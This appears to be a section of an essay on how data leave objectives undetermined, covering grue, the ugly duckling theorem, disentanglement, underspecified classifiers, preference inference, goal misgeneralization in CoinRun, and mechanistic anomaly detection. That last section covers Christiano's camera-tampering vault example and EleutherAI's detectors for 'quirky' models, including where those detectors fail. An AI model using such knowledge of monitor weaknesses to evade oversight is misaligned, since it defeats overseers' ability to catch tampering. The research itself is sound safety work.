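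## Other objectives that data leave undetermined

The bottler's photographs are consistent with opposite instructions about dusk, so the bottler has to say which is right. Philosophers describe a similar problem in everyday reasoning, and machine-learning researchers have found it in classifiers, in learned representations and in attempts to infer or train goals. In each case, a change that leaves the data untouched reverses a conclusion someone wanted to draw from them. The cases differ in what besides the data could settle the conclusion.

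### Green and grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman calls an object grue if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. If t is still in the future, every emerald found to be green so far is also grue. These emeralds therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first rule predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

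Suppose t is next New Year's Day. A detector with the rule "alarm unless grue" raises no alarms on the photographs of green bottles taken so far. From that day on, it accepts blue bottles and flags green ones.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject the word, because which words need a date in their definitions depends on the vocabulary we start with. An object is "bleen" if it is examined before t and is blue, or if it is not examined before t and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". The disagreement between the two furnace sensors is much like this, since each scale seems natural to someone who starts from it. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a long record of use in successful predictions, but that record is a fact about how people have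 used the words, and we can't learn it by examining emeralds.

For any particular t, someone can settle the dispute about emeralds by examining one after t. Likewise, more photographs of normal green bottles would count against the grue detector, because it would raise false alarms on them, but no number of such photographs would show whether to flag a brown bottle. People rarely notice that they need a preference for "green" over "grue" because they share a strong one, whereas the bottler and the recycler have no shared preference about brown glass.

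### Why similarity needs weights

Giving every possible property the same weight is one way to avoid favouring a vocabulary. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that this makes every pair of objects equally similar. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Three images are enough to show how it works. If a property is any way of picking out some of the three, there are 2³ = 8 properties:

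| Property | Intact bottle | Cracked bottle | Intact can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a wasp | no | no | no |
| Is a can | no | no | yes |
| Is cracked | no | yes | no |
| Is an intact bottle | yes | no | no |
| Is a bottle | yes | yes | no |
| Is intact | yes | no | yes |
| Is cracked or a can | no | yes | yes |
| Is in a photograph | yes | yes | yes |

The two bottles have the same answer in four rows, and so do the can and either bottle. With n objects, any two agree on exactly half of the 2ⁿ properties.

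Weighting the properties breaks the tie. If "is a bottle" counts for 5, "is intact" for 1 and everything else for 0, the intact bottle has a similarity of 5 to the cracked bottle and 1 to the can. Swapping the two weights makes the can more similar. A recycler might choose the first weighting and a glass inspector the second.

The theorem is also an extreme case of the problem with rich representations. Three yes-or-no features allow eight different descriptions of an object, and one can compute 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no features from those three. Any two different descriptions differ on exactly 128 of the 256, so the distances between descriptions don't show which objects are alike.

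In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson calls the conclusion absurd and looks for an assumption to reject. One option is to say that only some descriptions correspond to real properties, which would exclude "is cracked or a can". Some pairs of objects would then be more alike than others, but the real properties would presumably include both colour and cracks, and a user would still have to weight them. In practice, no detector counts every property equally. The theorem explains why a detector needs a representation, but it doesn't imply that any particular representation will fail.

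### Separating factors without labels

A detector could leave the weighting to users if it first separated an image into factors such as lighting, position and damage. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues studied whether a network can find such factors from unlabelled images in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They assumed that independent factors z₁, …, z_d generate each image. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate.

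They prove that with two or more factors z, infinitely many invertible maps f preserve the factors' distribution while making every coordinate of f(z) depend on every factor. A model that uses f(z) in place of z can generate the same images equally often, so unlabelled images can't distinguish the two models. Le Lan and Dinh's proof that a map can swap two points' densities also relies on the freedom to choose an invertible map.

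Suppose a bottle's lean and the brightness of the scene are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. Now replace them with

u = (lean + brightness)/√2 and v = (lean − brightness)/√2.

These are also independent, and both follow a standard bell curve. A bottler who wants alarms only for leaning bottles sets a limit of 2, in either direction, on what is supposed to be the coordinate for lean:

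| Image | Lean | Brightness | u | Alarm if the coordinate is lean | Alarm if the coordinate is u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright bottle at dusk | 0 | −3 | −2.12 | no | yes |
| Leaning bottle in dim light | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | yes | no |

Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem does not make the task impossible in practice, since real images may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. To test existing biases, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

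The team also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures did not help much. Settings that had worked best on one dataset, by one disentanglement metric, matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when only the random seed changed. When the dataset and the metric changed too, the figure fell to 54.9%.

This makes it hard in practice for a detector to report lighting and damage separately. Labels can help, as nuisance labels did for Red PANDA on two of the same datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB.

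Disentanglement at least has a known target on such datasets, because their designers chose which factors to vary. Even if a one-class learner found every factor correctly, it would still lack a target, because a list containing lean, brightness and crack length does not determine which should raise an alarm.

### Classifiers that tie

Labels narrow the choice of model but do not always determine it. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On unseen ImageNet photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated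 ones.

A larger classifier, pretrained on many more images, was more accurate but had the same problem. The standard deviation of its accuracy was again about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but 1.9 points on photographs with very low contrast.

The team's example of an epidemic shows how such ties arise. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. This growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so early case counts fit both versions. But if almost everyone is susceptible at first, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 4.5% in the second. More precise early counts would not distinguish the two versions, but a medical study of how long patients stay infectious would.

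D'Amour and colleagues distinguish ties between predictors from cases where the wrong rule fits the training data better. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous. A classifier trained on such photographs predicts the diagnosis better if it uses the ink, so making it ignore the ink can lower its accuracy on similar photographs. Choosing among tied predictors need not lower accuracy. The one-class gap is a tie, because a detector can ignore dusk without raising more false alarms in daylight.

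Unlike in one-class learning, labels here exclude rules on both sides of the boundary. If the bottler labels the cracked bottle as an anomaly, only 16 of the 32 patterns of alarms remain, and each further label halves the number again. The 50 classifiers can also be tested against an agreed answer, since a pixelated dog is still a dog, whereas there is no agreed answer for the bottle at dusk.

### Inferring what someone wants

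A detector might learn which deviations matter by observing someone who already knows. Suppose a worker at the recycling plant takes every brown bottle off the belt and leaves the green ones. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to use such behaviour to infer a person's reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the worker's behaviour as π = p(R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the worker's skills and biases. An observer sees only π, and very different pairs can produce it:

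| Reward function | Planner | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Removing brown bottles is good | Chooses the best action | Removes brown bottles |
| Removing brown bottles is bad | Chooses the worst action | Removes brown bottles |
| Nothing matters | Follows a fixed routine | Removes brown bottles |

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. More observation does not help, because all three explanations still fit even when, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer already knows what the worker would do in every situation.

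Preferring the simplest explanation might seem to solve this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the worker's behaviour, and the fixed routine adds almost nothing to that minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little extra code, so simplicity can't separate a preference from its opposite. (Both results require a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.)

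They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the fixed routine, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate or wine. They support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation can't supply. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

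As in one-class learning, more data of the same kind can't supply the missing information. But the worker rejects bottles as well as accepting them, so a classifier can learn to copy the worker without a theory of what the worker wants. The missing information matters when someone wants to improve on the worker's decisions. If one brown bottle in fifty stays on the belt, the plant has to decide whether the worker missed it or meant to leave it. Most people would assume that the worker is trying to do the job, but an engineer has no equally safe assumption about whether an unknown user wants an alarm at dusk.

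### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward, but the agent can still learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. An agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the team put it in random places the agent could reach.

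The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running to the end had earned the same reward as seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill, in which an agent gets stuck.

The team also tested whether the agents were pursuing "move right" or "go to the wall", since both explained their behaviour. When the team made the wall permeable, agents that reached it passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chose the agents' actions.

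Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues more closely resembles the one-class gap. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They note that this is a mistake only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The training reward does not determine whether colour or shape matters, and nothing about the maze makes either answer more sensible.

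The problem can occur even when the rules don't fit the training data equally well. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent kept using location even after the cheese was moved around within a small area in the top right corner, so that the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. The agent relied less on location only when the area became quite large. Inductive bias can therefore outweigh some evidence in the training data, as well as determine the choice between rules that fit equally well.

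New feedback can correct the agents. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. When the coin is not at the end of a level, an agent that reaches the end without it earns nothing, so training discourages the wrong goal. A one-class learner gets no such feedback, because it cannot learn to reject a crack from photographs of intact bottles.

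New situations may help even without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information and generalised correctly. Levels where the coin and the wall are apart show that there is a choice between them but not which one earns points, so the learning method must have favoured the coin.

### Outputs produced for a different reason

Some researchers want to apply anomaly detection to the internal workings of AI models, an idea called mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano set it out in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.

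Christiano imagines a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will record. In the trusted training data, a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. For a new input, the model may correctly predict the same picture because a robber will steal the diamond and either leave a fake or tamper with the cameras.

Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output, such as whether it predicts a diamond on camera, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted data. For a new input x*, the method measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation in the trusted data. An input is an anomaly if the model handles it differently from the trusted data, whether or not the input looks unusual. An unusual input, such as a photograph of a bottle at dusk, could therefore be normal.

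Christiano acknowledges that nobody yet has an adequate definition of a "reason" or an explanation. If one existed, the method would start with a number ε larger than the total share of bad reasons in the trusted data. Any set of reasons that accounted for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases would count as "plausibly good". The method would flag a new case if at least one plausibly good set failed to explain it.

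The next table applies this rule, with ε = 1%, to two invented training sets. For simplicity, each case has only one reason.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share in set 1 | Flagged? | Share in set 2 | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | no | 98.7% | no |
| A guard stops the robber | 2.5% | no | 0.8% | yes |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% | yes | 0.5% | yes |

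In set 1, the reasons other than the guard would explain only 97.5% of the cases, so every plausibly good set of reasons includes the guard. In set 2, they still explain 99.2%, so the method treats a successful defence like tampering. It flags reasons because they are rare, much as a density detector flags rare inputs.

The result also depends on how we divide the reasons. If we split the guard in set 1 into five guards, each responsible for 0.5% of the cases, the method flags all five. Christiano gives a more extreme example, in which a billion equally important factors explain why the diamond appears safe and no single one can be told apart from tampering. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between mechanisms are large enough to count, just as someone had to decide whether dark grey was a separate colour from black.

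Christiano's most serious objection to the method is that "sometimes we want to do things for unusual reasons". If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering. A reader called Vaniver replied to the Alignment Forum version of the essay (paulfchristiano, 2022) that important cases are typically like this. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, discussed the related problem of connecting mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour.

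One possible answer uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a guard stops the robber, the picture and the plate reading agree because the diamond is still there and safe. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings still agree, but for a different reason. The method could then accept the new defence and still flag the tampering. The second sensor helps by adding information about what the user cares about, which is the thing both sensors were installed to measure. Christiano considers this approach plausible but says it depends on details that are still missing.

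### Alice, Bob and the choice of mechanism

The experiments so far use simpler stand-ins for a "reason". The research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with the name Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. A detector learns from the answers to Alice prompts and has to flag the answers to Bob prompts.

In this design, a detector can succeed just by responding to an unfamiliar name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted data contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test contained hard questions with other names for both characters, so the hard questions with Alice-like names served as pseudo-anomalies. With more names, a standard detector did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

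The results varied widely between tasks. These are average AUROCs over the detectors tested on two small models from 2023 and 2024:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Both models had learned to answer differently for the two characters on these tasks, so the low scores are failures to detect a real difference. These results may not hold for today's much larger models.

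Measuring something closer to a mechanism did not consistently improve detection. With the same scoring rule, detectors based on each network part's effect on the answer averaged 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, while detectors based on internal activations averaged 0.846 and 0.762. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* likewise found that no mechanistic method it tested consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Scoring whole batches of test data worked better than scoring one input at a time, but the user must be able to wait for a batch.

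Guessing the kind of anomaly did not help much either. One detector used a classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, on the assumption that Bob's faulty answers would resemble misconceptions. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral, where most of the unguided detectors scored above 0.8.

Bob's rule sometimes gives the same answer as Alice. A standard detector on Mistral separated the two characters slightly better on questions where their answers matched (0.828) than on questions where they differed (0.790). By Christiano's definition, alarms when the answers match are correct because the model reached the same answer in a different way, but a user who cares only about wrong answers would call many of them false alarms.
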